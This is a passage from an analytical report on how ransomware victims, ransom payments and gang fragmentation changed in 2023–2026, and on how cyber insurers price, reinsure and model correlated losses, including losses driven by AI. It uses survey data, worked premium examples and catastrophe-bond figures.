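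The mid-market's share can stay steady while the mix of firms within it changes, because the category covers firms with revenues from $10 million to $1 billion.

| Victim's yearly revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $50 million | 1,171 | 1,391 | 1,821 |
| $50 million to $500 million | 1,023 | 970 | 1,474 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 126 | 70 | 45 |

Over the two years, the number of victims rose 56% in the smallest band and 44% in the middle one, and fell 64% in the largest. The shift towards smaller firms was modest. The smallest band's share of mid-market victims rose from 50.5% to 54.5%, and was 53.5% in the first half of 2026.

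The smallest band's share of attacks peaked at 57.2% in 2024, the year of the police operation against LockBit. Attacks on the two larger bands fell that year, while attacks on the smallest rose 19%. Attacks on the middle band then jumped 52% in 2025. Police action against gangs that targeted bigger companies explains this fall and recovery better than AI does, because attacks that AI had made cheaper would not have become more expensive again in 2025.

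The other 3,555 incidents in Black Kite's data, those outside the mid-market, involved organisations with either less than $10 million or more than $1 billion in revenue. The mid-market figures don't show how many were in each group. A large increase in the number of very small victims should have reduced the mid-market share, but a fall in the number of very large victims could have offset this effect.

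Black Kite's percentages imply about 2,340 incidents with known revenue in the first half of 2026, while Check Point counted 4,261 names on leak sites worldwide. Some of the difference comes from regions outside Black Kite's figures. The rest are victims whose revenue Black Kite couldn't verify, and small private companies are the most likely to be in that group.

Coveware measures its clients by number of employees, and its median has moved around a lot.

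| Quarter | Median victim | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 362 employees | $140,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 200 employees | $325,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 500 employees | $300,750 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 750 employees | $150,000 |

The figure of 362 was already 27% higher than the quarter before. The figure for early 2026 is calculated from the 50% rise that Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports for the following quarter. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 38% of Coveware's cases involved organisations with 11 to 100 employees. Two quarters later that share had fallen to 18%, and organisations with more than 10,000 employees made up 19%.

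The rise in the median size of organisations in Coveware's cases, from 200 to 750 employees, is the opposite of what the cheap-attack argument predicts, but it is weak evidence. Coveware's percentages by industry fit totals of only about 111, 85 and 99 cases in the last three quarters of the table. With so few cases, at organisations with anywhere from a dozen to over 100,000 employees, chance alone would double or halve the median in some quarters. The overall rise is probably too large to be chance, but it could reflect a change in who hires Coveware. Coveware's *Cyber Extortion Review* warns that its casework is not a representative sample.

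Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) argues that the median victim gets smaller when opportunistic ransomware-as-a-service groups are busiest, and larger when data thieves go after big companies. This fits the second quarter of 2026, but not the end of 2025, when the two leading opportunistic groups, Akira and Qilin, dropped from 44% of cases to 27% but the median victim got 45% smaller.

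Coveware finds that large companies are more exposed to attackers who impersonate or deceive staff, while criminals more often get into smaller ones through unpatched software and poorly secured remote access. That supports Murphy and Stone's argument about late patches, and suggests that automated attacks on known flaws would reach small firms first.

Small organisations are also somewhat worse at stopping an attack once it has begun. Sophos found that 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. If p in the targeting rule differs by that much, the smallest payment that makes an attack worthwhile is about 18% lower for the small organisations. The survey excluded organisations with fewer than 100 employees.

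Two other sources point to fairly small victims, but neither shows a trend. NordStellar, a security company, found that organisations with 51 to 200 employees and those with $5 million to $25 million in revenue suffered the most attacks in the third quarter of 2025. These organisations are smaller than Coveware's median client in the same quarter, as one would expect if the smallest victims don't hire negotiators. Cowbell, which sells cyber policies on behalf of insurers, saw 45% more ransomware attacks in 2025, and its average ransom payment was about 44% lower than in 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Cowbell credits better negotiation and better-prepared customers for the lower payments, but smaller victims would also lower the average, and Cowbell doesn't split its figures by revenue. The 45% rise in attacks may partly reflect growth in its number of customers.

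Small firms make up most victims partly because there are so many of them, so their share of victims doesn't show that criminals prefer them. Insurers' claims by revenue band would help show how often firms of each size are attacked, because an insurer also knows how many policyholders were not attacked. In Chubb's figures for 2025, large customers made claims about twice as often as middle-market ones.

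### Who pays

In the third quarter of 2026, the average ransom among Coveware's clients was $1,025,278 and the median was $400,000. Nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment, but Coveware gives that figure while discussing data theft, so it may not cover encryption cases.

GuidePoint's clients refused about as often. Six of the 29 clients it negotiated for in the quarter paid, or just under 21%, compared with nine of 18 a year earlier. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. With so few cases, chance could account for much of the fall in the share that paid. GuidePoint also says it tends to get severe cases, in which victims are more likely to consider paying.

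Sophos found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted had paid. Coveware's rate was much lower, at 23% in the first quarter of 2026, when Sophos was collecting its answers, but it covers all of Coveware's clients, whether or not their data was encrypted. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in the Sophos survey, so those payers were about 27% of all its victims, which is close to Coveware's rate.

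Whether an attack halts a victim's operations seems to affect the decision to pay more than the victim's size does. Payments by Coveware's clients are concentrated among victims of groups that encrypt data. Of the clients who faced only data theft, 19% paid in the third quarter of 2025, 25% in the fourth quarter and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. In the Sophos survey, local and state governments, which can't easily suspend services, paid more often than any other sector, at 72%.

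The evidence on how a firm's size affects payment is weaker. In late 2025 Coveware thought mid-market firms paid more readily than large ones, but by spring 2026 it thought mid-market and smaller firms had become more resilient. It based both views on quarterly averages, not on payment rates for victims of each size.

Large organisations are still tempting targets because the few that pay can pay large sums. Multiplying Coveware's payment rate by its average payment gives the criminals' average income per case, which was about $87,000 in the third quarter of 2025, $118,000 in the fourth and $156,000 in the first quarter of 2026. The payment rate barely changed, so the increase came from larger payments, which Coveware attributes to a small number of big settlements.

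*Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that gangs are also asking for more, with the median demand on large companies nearly doubling to $2 million in Sophos' latest study. Demands only show what criminals hope to get, but GuidePoint traced payments to ShinyHunters that averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. Stealing data without encrypting anything can therefore still pay well when the data are sensitive enough. In CL0P's latest campaign, which mostly took engineering files, GuidePoint confirmed no payments.

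If criminals respond to these returns, cheaper tools will send some of them after large companies, a possibility that Murray and colleagues allowed for.

### Why no gang dominates any more

The largest gang's share of Coveware's cases fell from 34% to 6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A fall like this would be expected if cheap tools let newcomers compete with established gangs, but police action also breaks up large gangs.

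The comparison exaggerates the change because it starts at a peak. Akira had its 34% share in the middle of a surge, and Arete (2025) attributed more than half of its own cases that August to the group. Leak sites also show less fragmentation than Coveware's cases. Qilin and The Gentlemen together claimed about a quarter of the victims listed on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, but made up only 10% of Coveware's cases. Coveware's cases also include attacks by independent criminals, whom it calls lone wolves, and many of them may not run a leak site.

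The ten largest ransomware groups had 56% of claimed victims in the third quarter of 2025, according to Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025*, after the RansomHub and 8Base brands had vanished and smaller groups had filled the gap. By early 2026, Check Point's figure for the top ten was back at 71%. This fits the police explanation that affiliates scatter when a big gang falls and then gather around a new one.

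The rest of 2026 fits it less well. This table applies Davison's reported top-ten shares to Check Point's totals, with the last two columns rounded to the nearest 50. The totals for the first two quarters come from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Claimed victims | Top ten's share | Top ten's victims | Other groups' victims |
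|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,122 | 71% | 1,500 | 600 |
| Second | 2,139 | 58% | 1,250 | 900 |
| Third | 2,830 | 49% | 1,400 | 1,450 |

Between the first and second quarters, the smaller groups gained about as many victims as the top ten lost, as one would expect if affiliates had changed gangs. In the third quarter both gained victims, the smaller groups far more. Affiliates changing gangs wouldn't by itself add nearly 700 victims in one quarter, so either the same people were attacking more organisations or new people had joined.

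There are other signs that starting a ransomware business has become easier. The average price of access to a network fell from about $1,427 to $439 in the three years to early 2026. Darkweb IQ attributed the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen login details. Check Point concluded from The Gentlemen's leaked chats that building a top-three ransomware business now takes very little.

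The number of gangs is weaker evidence. Check Point counted 117 active brands in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. But about 25 of the 91 brands from the second quarter claimed no victims in the third. A brand is just a name and a website, and a crew can start a new one to avoid police attention. New gangs also have the most to gain from padding their lists with old or invented victims.

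Police action better explains 2024, when ransom totals fell and gangs turned to smaller companies, while cheaper access better explains the third quarter of 2026. How much AI contributed is uncertain, because stolen logins were already making access cheaper before AI agents could carry out attacks.

### What the data favour

The data mostly support the view that attackers are limited by their ability to get paid. The number of victims they claimed rose by half in 2025, but their income stayed flat. The median payment went up, and the mid-market's share of victims hardly changed. There was some movement towards firms with $10 million to $50 million in revenue, but no sign of large sums coming from very small firms.

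That conclusion covers the period before attacks became largely automated. Black Kite's figures and the Coveware medians above end in June 2026, and the FBI says criminals have used the ARTEX program since at least August. According to Hinton, GuidePoint's third-quarter report describes one attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to break into print-management software at 395 organisations in 48 countries, at least 11 of them within 26 seconds. GuidePoint expects more frequent losses at organisations that were once too small or obscure to be worth a person's time. This is a forecast, and the 395 break-ins did not necessarily lead to payments.

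A better test would survey organisations whether or not they had been attacked. A statistical agency could draw a random sample of firms in each revenue band every year, including firms with under $10 million, and ask whether anyone had tried to extort them, whether their business had stopped, and what they had paid. The survey would count refusals, undisclosed payments and uninsured losses. If 1% of small firms faced extortion in one year and 2% in the next, the agency would need about 2,300 small firms in each year's sample to have a good chance of detecting the change. Adding the victim's revenue to FinCEN's reports would be cheaper, and would show whether small firms were making more payments in total, but not how many had been attacked and refused to pay.

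## The case that insurers can price AI-driven losses

Insurers can set premiums by estimating how many of their policyholders will claim in the coming year and what the average claim will cost, without predicting whom criminals will attack next. Optimists expect AI mainly to raise the number of claims, and Swiss Re says AI-related claims are still limited. Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026) lists the main causes of insured losses as ransomware, data breaches, emails that trick staff into sending money to a criminal, and floods of traffic that knock a service offline. Insurers were paying for all four before criminals had AI tools, and they can charge more if these claims become more frequent.

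Insurance supervisors partly agree. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a paper by staff of the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, write that "average ransomware" is not the industry's core challenge. They worry more about events that cause losses on many policies at once, which insurers handle with separate models and reinsurance.

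### Building a premium

Expected claims on a policy like those Chubb sells to middle-market customers come to about $38,000 a year. The premium also has to cover expenses and the cost of capital, and this example uses invented numbers for both.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 such policies. Brokers' commissions, staff costs and taxes take up 30% of each premium. The insurer also keeps $600 million of its owners' money, or $60,000 a policy, to pay claims in a year when premiums fall short. The owners could invest that money elsewhere, so they want an extra 10% a year for putting it at risk.

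| Part of the premium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected claims (5% of $759,000) | $38,000 |
| Cost of capital (10% of $60,000) | $6,000 |
| Expenses (30% of the premium) | $19,000 |
| Premium | $63,000 |

Expenses take up 30% of the premium, so the insurer divides the sum of claims and the cost of capital, about $44,000, by 0.7 to get the premium.

The insurer then adjusts the price for each applicant's size, industry and security, and for the trend it expects. If it forecasts 6 claims per 100 policies instead of 5, the average premium rises 17%, to about $74,000. That is less than the 20% increase in claims because the cost of capital hasn't changed.

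### Why twice as many claims can be easier to predict

The total cost of a year's claims varies because both their number and their sizes do. Claim sizes vary a lot, since one stopped factory can cost as much as dozens of small data leaks. A common measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. If the standard deviation of a single claim is three times the average claim, and claims are independent, the standard deviation of the year's total is

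m·√(10n)

where n is the expected number of claims and m is the average claim. (The 10 is one plus three squared.) Doubling n doubles the expected total but multiplies the spread by only the square root of two, about 1.41.

| | 5 claims per 100 policies | 10 claims per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 500 | 1,000 |
| Expected total cost | $380 million | $759 million |
| Standard deviation of the total | $54 million | $76 million |
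| Spread as a share of the total | 14% | 10% |
| Likely range, 19 years in 20 | $275–485 million | $610–910 million |

With more claims, unusually expensive and unusually cheap ones offset each other better. The year's total becomes less predictable in dollars but more predictable as a share of premiums, which determines whether the insurer makes money. The spread also falls for an insurer with only 500 policies, from 63% of the total to 45%, though it starts much higher.

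If the insurer expected the doubling and kept its capital unchanged, it would charge about $117,000 a policy, 86% more than before. It could price the risk without difficulty, but many customers might not want to buy at that price.

### Keeping up between renewals

An insurer usually fixes the price of a policy for a year, but it can influence how likely a claim is before it sells the policy and while the policy runs. Most of its tools work by finding out which customers are exposed.

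Suppose half of the 10,000 policyholders install security updates promptly and make 3 claims per 100 policies, while the other half install them late and make 7. If AI doubles claims only among the late half, the overall rate rises 70%, from 5 to 8.5 per 100. An insurer that can't tell the two groups apart has to charge everyone for the increase, which gives the firms that update promptly a good reason to leave for a competitor that can.

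Outside scans help insurers separate the late firms from the rest. Software examines an applicant's systems from the internet, as an attacker would, and looks for out-of-date programs or remote access that anyone can reach. The insurer can then charge more, or make the repair a condition of cover. If all the late firms caught up, the overall rate would be 3 per 100, lower than before AI. If the insurer turned them away, the rate would also be 3, but half the customers would be gone. The insurer would count either outcome as successful pricing. Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations are the most likely to be turned away.

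Pain and Romanosky find that insurers often set minimum security standards, watch for new threats and warn clients about weaknesses during the policy. Warnings are the quickest of these tools. When a supplier announces a serious flaw, the insurer can search its customer list for the affected software and contact those companies the same day, without waiting for renewal. Customers still have to act on the warning, and they have little time, since Surnow estimates 1.5 days between publication and attack.

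Most insurers have a limited view inside their clients' networks. Pain and Romanosky add that clients underuse the security services included in their policies, partly because they fear that what they reveal will affect next year's price. An outside scan can't show whether a client's backups work.

Policy terms also reduce what insurers pay. Many of the additional break-ins that cheap attacks cause may lead only to a clean-up costing, say, $30,000, with no serious ransom demand. If the policy has a $50,000 retention, the policyholder pays all of that. Limits cap what the insurer pays on large claims. If nine claims cost $300,000 each and a tenth costs $6 million, the average is $870,000, but a $3 million limit reduces the insurer's average to $570,000. A sublimit on ransoms would also protect the insurer if criminals began demanding more from insured victims.

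CyberCube, a company that sells cyber risk models to insurers, argues that underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price, should now look for different things. Its threat briefing for the first half of 2026 recommends three changes, according to CyberCube's *Rise of AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (2026):

- Underwriters should concentrate on how well a company controls its logins and how long it takes to install updates, since these largely determine how an attack spreads and becomes a loss.
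- They should judge how quickly a company could recover, as well as how well it detects and contains attacks.
- They should examine how it governs its AI agents, the programs that act on its behalf. That covers what each agent has permission to do, which systems it can reach, whether the company logs its actions, and whether a single agent can carry out a sensitive task alone.

The second recommendation responds to the speed of AI-driven attacks. William Altman, who wrote the briefing, says AI shortens the time between a break-in and the disruption it causes, sometimes so much that the damage comes before anyone can contain it. The cost of lost income may then depend more on how quickly a company recovers than on its preventive measures. The manufacturer in the first section lost $900,000 of income in nine days, or $100,000 a day. If it had restarted in four days, the insurer would have paid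 $1.95 million instead of $2.45 million. The first and third recommendations mostly reduce how often customers claim, and faster recovery reduces the size of claims, so an insurer that followed all three could offset some of AI's effect on both.

### Modelling the large events

For events that would hit thousands of policyholders at once, insurers rely on catastrophe models instead of past claims. A few specialist companies supply these models.

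The insurer gives the model a list of its policies, with each customer's size, industry, limit and retention and, where it knows them, the cloud provider and software the customer relies on. The modellers add a catalogue of imagined events, each with an estimated yearly probability. For every event, the software calculates which policyholders would suffer losses, how much each would lose and how much of that its policy would pay. Here is a catalogue of three events, with invented numbers, for the insurer with 10,000 policies.

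| Event | Chance in a year | Cost to the insurer | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass data theft through shared software | 2% | $200 million | $4 million |
| Two-day failure of a cloud provider | 1% | $600 million | $6 million |
| Malicious program that spreads by itself | 0.25% | $1.5 billion | $3.75 million |

The model gives an average cost of about $13.8 million a year, or $1,400 a policy, which would raise the $63,000 premium to about $65,000 once expenses are included. It also gives the chance of losing more than a given amount. Each year, this insurer has about a 1 in 80 chance of an event that costs at least $600 million and a 1 in 400 chance of one that costs $1.5 billion. Its $600 million of capital could absorb either of the first two events but not the third. A real model has thousands of events and simulates many thousands of possible years, but its output has the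 same form.

The probabilities are the least certain part, and AI could also change the catalogue of events. CyberCube wants modellers to account for many companies' dependence on the same AI models, cloud platforms and computing suppliers. If thousands of policyholders relied on one AI provider for their operations, its failure would be an event like the cloud outage in the table.

### Passing on the cost

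An insurer that doesn't want to hold capital against a $1.5 billion loss can pay others to carry part of it. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that quota shares still dominate cyber reinsurance. Insurers are increasingly buying cover for single events and stop-loss cover, which pays when a year's total claims exceed an agreed level.

How much reinsurers would pay for AI-driven losses depends on the type of contract. If ordinary claims doubled from $380 million to $759 million, a reinsurer with a 50% quota share would pay half of the increase, and a stop-loss contract might also pay. Cover for single events would pay nothing, because the increase would not have come from a single event.

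Excess-of-loss cover comes in layers, each starting where the one below it ends. Some insurers buy part of it from investors through catastrophe bonds. The investors put up the money at the start and earn interest for taking the risk. A company created for the purpose holds the money. If a large enough event happens, the money goes to the insurer. Otherwise, the investors get it back at the end.

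Beazley, one of the largest cyber insurers, raised $300 million through a catastrophe bond in December 2025 for cover until the end of 2028. The bond pays on Beazley's actual losses, but only when a single event is large enough. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), an entry in a directory of catastrophe bonds, lists the bond's three layers with the probabilities modelled when Beazley first offered it.

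| Beazley's loss from one event | Bond money for this layer | Chance of a payout in a year | Expected loss per year | Yearly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500–600 million | $60 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% |
| $600 million to $1 billion | $100 million | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% |
| $1–1.4 billion | $140 million | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% |

The bond covers only a share of each layer. If one event cost Beazley $900 million, the bottom layer would pay its full $60 million. The middle layer, which covers $100 million of a $400 million band of losses, would pay a quarter of the $300 million that fell within it, or $75 million. Beazley would receive $135 million in all.

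Beazley pays about $25 million a year for the whole bond and should get back an average of $3.7 million a year by the model's estimates, so the price is nearly seven times the expected loss. The average for all catastrophe bonds sold that quarter, most of them unrelated to cyber, was 2.44 times, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. Beazley's 2024 bonds had cost 10.71 times the expected loss, so investors had become more comfortable with the risk, though they still charged heavily for it.

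These investors would break even if losses were almost seven times the model's estimate, which optimists can call a large allowance for AI. The same price also shows how little the investors trust the model. Still, they agreed to cover a very large cyber event at a price insurers were willing to pay.

In Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026), Brittany Baker of CyberCube attributed a lack of new cyber catastrophe bonds in 2026 to the low price of ordinary reinsurance. Beazley still returned to the bond market in late November, seeking at least another $200 million, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

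The investment manager Man Group expects existing cyber catastrophe bonds to cope well with the spread of models like Claude Mythos, according to Artemis' *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (2026), because each event has to qualify alone and payouts start only at very large losses. That should reassure investors more than insurers, because losses from a surge of separate attacks stay with Beazley and its other reinsurers. Chubb's $150 million bond, priced at 8.5% according to Artemis, was the first cyber bond of its type to add up losses over a whole year.

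It can also be difficult to decide what counts as one event. The Geneva Association found that early cyber bonds varied in how they defined the events that trigger payment and the time limits on them. If a criminal's AI agents use one flaw to break into hundreds of companies over two months, the definition could determine whether Beazley collects $135 million or nothing.

### When last year's claims mislead

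All these calculations depend on an estimate of how often policyholders will claim, and attackers' abilities can change faster than the estimate does. An insurer setting prices in December 2026 might rely on claims from 2025, the last full year. If it sold one-year policies at those prices until December 2027, the last would expire three years after the newest claim in its data. The jump in AI models' results on AISI's test networks took eight months.

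Traditional insurance models assume a stable pattern of losses, which Currat and colleagues say cyber risk doesn't have. They cite figures from Beazley's security business, which saw 43% more active exploitation of software flaws in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. Exploited flaws don't turn into claims one for one, but insurers couldn't absorb a forecasting error of that size. In the example above, the insurer breaks even if claims cost 16% more than forecast. At a premium of about $72,000, the figure implied by the 2025 US loss ratio, it could absorb claims about a third above forecast.

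Ford (2026) argues in *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one* that underwriters now have to price a risk that keeps changing, and that the real danger is many policyholders claiming at once. He is vice-president of engineering at CyberCube, which sells tools for measuring that danger.

Optimists reply that insurers have survived mispricing before because they can change their prices quickly. Customers renew throughout the year, so an insurer can charge the new price to some of them every month. Suppose claims suddenly double and stay doubled but remain independent of one another, costing the insurer an extra $380 million a year. If it notices at once, it has to honour the old price only on policies already sold, which have six months left on average.

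| Time taken to notice | Claims that premiums don't cover |
|---|---|
| None | $190 million |
| Six months | $380 million |
| A year | $570 million |

With $600 million of capital, the insurer survives in every row, though only barely in the last. The most important factor is how quickly it notices that claims are becoming more frequent. A company whose factory has been stopped by ransomware calls its insurer within days, whereas the lawsuits that follow can take years. Insurers can therefore see a rise in frequency early, even when they don't yet know how much each claim will cost. They can also watch scans, test results and attacks on companies they don't insure, and raise prices before their own claims go up.

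Insurers don't have to raise prices for everyone. Warr, an underwriter at the insurer AXA XL, told S&P Global that if claims kept coming, he would expect prices to rise most in the industries that criminals attacked most.

But an insurer that sees the danger first may not be able to raise prices alone, because it loses customers if its rivals don't follow. Rosanes notes that Anthropic's evidence of cheaper attacks arrived when premiums were already under pressure. In one scenario described by S&P Global, the whole market corrects too late, and insurers could lose money for several years before raising prices sharply, offering less cover and tightening their standards, much as they did in 2021. An insurer can also sell less. Beazley's total premiums fell 4% in the first half of 2026, led by cuts to its cyber business, and its chief executive said it was reducing risk in areas that had become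 unprofitable, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Beazley de-risks cyber book as Bermuda platform gains momentum* (2026).

Repricing therefore protects insurers better than it protects their customers. A company whose premium nearly doubles after a wave of attacks may drop its policy and be uninsured during the next one.

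## The case that correlated losses cannot be priced

Raising prices after a bad year helps only insurers that survived it, so pessimists worry less about a rise in ordinary claims than about many claims arriving at once and costing more than insurers could cover with premiums customers would accept.

### What a little correlation does

Take a pool of n policies, each with a chance p of a claim in the coming year. Let ρ be the correlation between any two policyholders' claims, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always claim in the same years. The variance of the number of claims, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

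n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If n policies each have a probability p of a claim and the claims are independent, the number of claims has a variance of n·p(1 − p). A positive correlation ρ between every pair of claims multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the same small correlation raises the variance by a larger factor in a large pool than in a small one.

With 10,000 policies, a 2% chance of a claim and $200,000 per claim, the insurer expects 200 claims costing $40 million.

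| Correlation (ρ) | Chance of a claim from one policyholder if another has claimed | Standard deviation of the year's total | Independent policies with the same relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $2.8 million | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 3% | $28 million | 99 |
| 0.05 | 7% | $63 million | 20 |

A correlation of 0.01 between policies' losses would be hard to notice in daily business, yet in a pool of 10,000 policies it makes the year's total loss about ten times as uncertain as it would be if the losses were independent. Selling more policies doesn't help much, because at that correlation a pool of a million is no steadier, relative to its size, than 100 independent policies.

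Doubling the number of independent claims, by comparison, would raise the standard deviation only to $3.9 million.

### One bad year in fifty

The formula treats every year alike, but the correlation that worries insurers comes mostly from rare events. Suppose that once in 50 years, on average, something hits 30% of the same 10,000 policyholders. The 3,000 claims cost $600 million. That averages $12 million a year, but the insurer needs the whole $600 million when the event happens. At 8% a year, holding that much capital costs $48 million a year.

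Ordinary claims cost $40 million, so the insurer now has to collect $100 million a year before expenses, or $10,000 a policy instead of $4,000. The event adds $60 million a year, five times its expected cost. Beazley pays nearly seven times the expected loss on its catastrophe bond, so much of that price may be the cost of keeping money ready.

Underestimating the size of the event costs an insurer more than underestimating its probability. If the event comes once in 25 years, the insurer should have charged another $12 million a year. If it hits 60% of the pool instead of 30%, the insurer should have charged another $60 million a year, and will be $600 million short when the event comes.

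Growth doesn't solve this either. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, derive a limit for insurers that cover the mistakes of AI agents, and it applies to any shared shock. If q is the yearly chance of the shock, then as the pool grows, the standard deviation of the average cost per policy approaches

√(q(1 − q)) × (cost per policy in a shock year − cost per policy in a normal year)

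Here that is 0.14 × ($64,000 − $4,000), or $8,400 a policy, however many policies the insurer sells. The average cost is only $5,200.

An insurer is also unlikely to learn about the event from its own records. The chance that ten years pass without a one-in-50-year event is 82%. Claims data from ten years without the event would show almost no correlation, although the true correlation is about 0.07 when the event is included.

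### Correlation inside a firm and between firms

Insurers knew about this problem long before AI. In *Cyber-Insurance Revisited* (2005), the computer scientist Rainer Böhme traced it to the dominance of a few computer systems. He argued that when most policyholders run the same software, one flaw produces many claims, and insurers have to add a surcharge that makes cover hard to sell. He concluded that insurers therefore couldn't supply cover to a large part of the market. He also suggested that if insurers charged less to customers with less common systems, more firms might choose those systems, and losses would be less correlated.

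Correlated failures inside a single firm, by contrast, give it a good reason to buy insurance. Imagine a firm with 100 computers, each with a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs $2,000. If the failures are independent, the firm loses an average of $4,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about $2,800, and can pay that out of its ordinary budget. If all the computers fail together or not at all, the expected loss is still $4,000, but the firm now has a 2% chance of losing $200,000.

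*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) combines the two effects in one model of the market. Correlation within a firm affects whether the firm wants cover, and correlation between firms affects what the insurer has to charge. An attack by a dishonest employee can do severe damage throughout one company without affecting any other, so it suits insurance well. A worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, is worse for the insurer because it can hit many computers in each of many companies.

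Böhme and Kataria looked for correlation between firms using attack logs from 35 decoy computers around the world. Attacks on the computers tended to rise and fall together. But the logs record attempted attacks rather than losses, and they date from the era of worms such as Blaster and Sasser, so they provide little evidence about correlation between claims today.

Later work showed how correlation makes extreme losses more likely. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) modelled 200 risks, each with a 20% chance of costing $1 million, so the expected total is $40 million. If the risks are independent, a $100 million year is practically impossible, since it lies more than ten standard deviations above the average. When a common cause, such as a new flaw in standard software, determined 30% of the chance of loss, a $100 million year became a real possibility,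 even though the average was still $40 million.

Böhme and colleagues also explain why an insurer can't solve the problem just by measuring correlations. Estimating correlations takes far more data than estimating averages. Researchers have also shown that when a few hubs in a network have a great many connections, nobody can work out the distribution of total losses from a random sample of the network's members. An insurer sees only its own customers, who are at best a sample, and it may not know that two of them depend on the same small, uninsured supplier.

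### The tests of insurability

Insurance scholars have long used a checklist, published by Berliner in 1982, to decide which risks private insurers can carry. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses it into six tests and applies them to the failure of an AI model that thousands of companies use. The table compares the results with a rough judgement of ordinary ransomware on the same tests.

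| Test | Ordinary ransomware | Failure of a shared AI model (Leung and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur by chance | Mostly | Yes |
| Insurers can estimate probability and cost | Yes, from past claims | Partly |
| Losses are independent | Mostly | No |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Yes, the policy limit | No |
| The premium suits both sides | Yes, for firms that buy | No |
| The customer doesn't cause the loss on purpose | Yes | Yes |

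Leung and colleagues say the failures on independence and affordability matter most. A problem with the model affects every insured company that uses it at the same time, and a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than any customer would pay. They also note that a shared model can start giving bad answers after an update, without the name, date and measured wind speed that identify a hurricane. That makes it hard to write a contract that defines which event triggers a payout.

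The claim that the loss has no bound is too strong, because policies have limits. 10,000 policies with $3 million limits can cost the insurer at most $30 billion. But that is 50 times the $600 million of capital in the example above, so the bound offers little reassurance.

A high price also doesn't mean that a risk can't be priced. In the example, the average customer pays $10,000 before expenses for cover worth $5,200 in expected claims. Some mid-market firms would accept that rather than risk $200,000, but many smaller firms would go without. An insurer can therefore fail the affordability test with smaller firms while passing it with large companies.

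### How AI could make claims arrive together

Firms can have losses at the same time because they rely on the same technology or because harm spreads from one to another. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) treats these as separate kinds of risk that need separate models. AI could make both risks worse.

Firms that use the same software share its flaws, but attackers used to be slow enough that customers had time to fix them. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 policyholders use a product with a newly published flaw, and each day a tenth of those still exposed install the update. Attackers then try all the exposed firms at once and get into one in ten of them. If they start after three weeks, which used to be roughly how long it took to develop an attack, only about 440 firms are still exposed and 44 make claims. If they start after two days, about 3,240 are exposed and 324 make claims.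 At $200,000 per claim, that is about $65 million from one flaw, more than the insurer expected to pay in the whole year.

The attackers also need to reach thousands of firms in a few days. That used to take a large crew or purpose-built software, as in CL0P's campaigns. The attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to break into 395 organisations shows that one person's reach is growing.

For losses that spread, small improvements can matter a great deal. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a standard model of contagion. Both work for the US Federal Reserve, though the views are their own. Let β be the average number of other firms that each victim infects. If β is 0.9, an outbreak dies out after about ten victims on average. Once β goes above 1, a single infection can reach a fixed share S of all the connected firms, where

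S = 1 − e^(−βS)

At a β of 1.2, S is 31%. So a third more infections per victim, from 0.9 to 1.2, can turn an outbreak of about ten firms into one that reaches 3,100 out of 10,000, close to the one-in-50-year event above. The model assumes that companies are connected at random, which real ones aren't, and most outbreaks at a β of 1.2 still die out. But because of the threshold, insurers might see no warning in their claims while attackers' tools improved enough to raise β from 0.7 to 0.9.

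Losses could also become more correlated if many criminals relied on the same few models. Lohn's reassuring formula for layers of defence assumed that every attacker tries something different. If 100 criminals using one model all tried the same approach, they would be closer to a single attacker. A firm with three weak defences would then have an 8% chance of a break-in instead of near certainty, but firms with the same weakness would be breached together. An insurer could have fewer claims overall and still face a greater risk of many at once. How similar attacks become when criminals share a model is an open question.

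Customers' own use of AI creates new things to share. CyberCube's report *Machine State of Mind*, which Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, describes, sorts AI-driven losses into six families:

- lawsuits and penalties over how a company built its AI or handled protected information;
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on;
- wrong decisions by an AI that acts by itself;
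- injuries and damage to property;
- attacks in which criminals use AI;
- failures of a shared AI model, connector or computing supplier.

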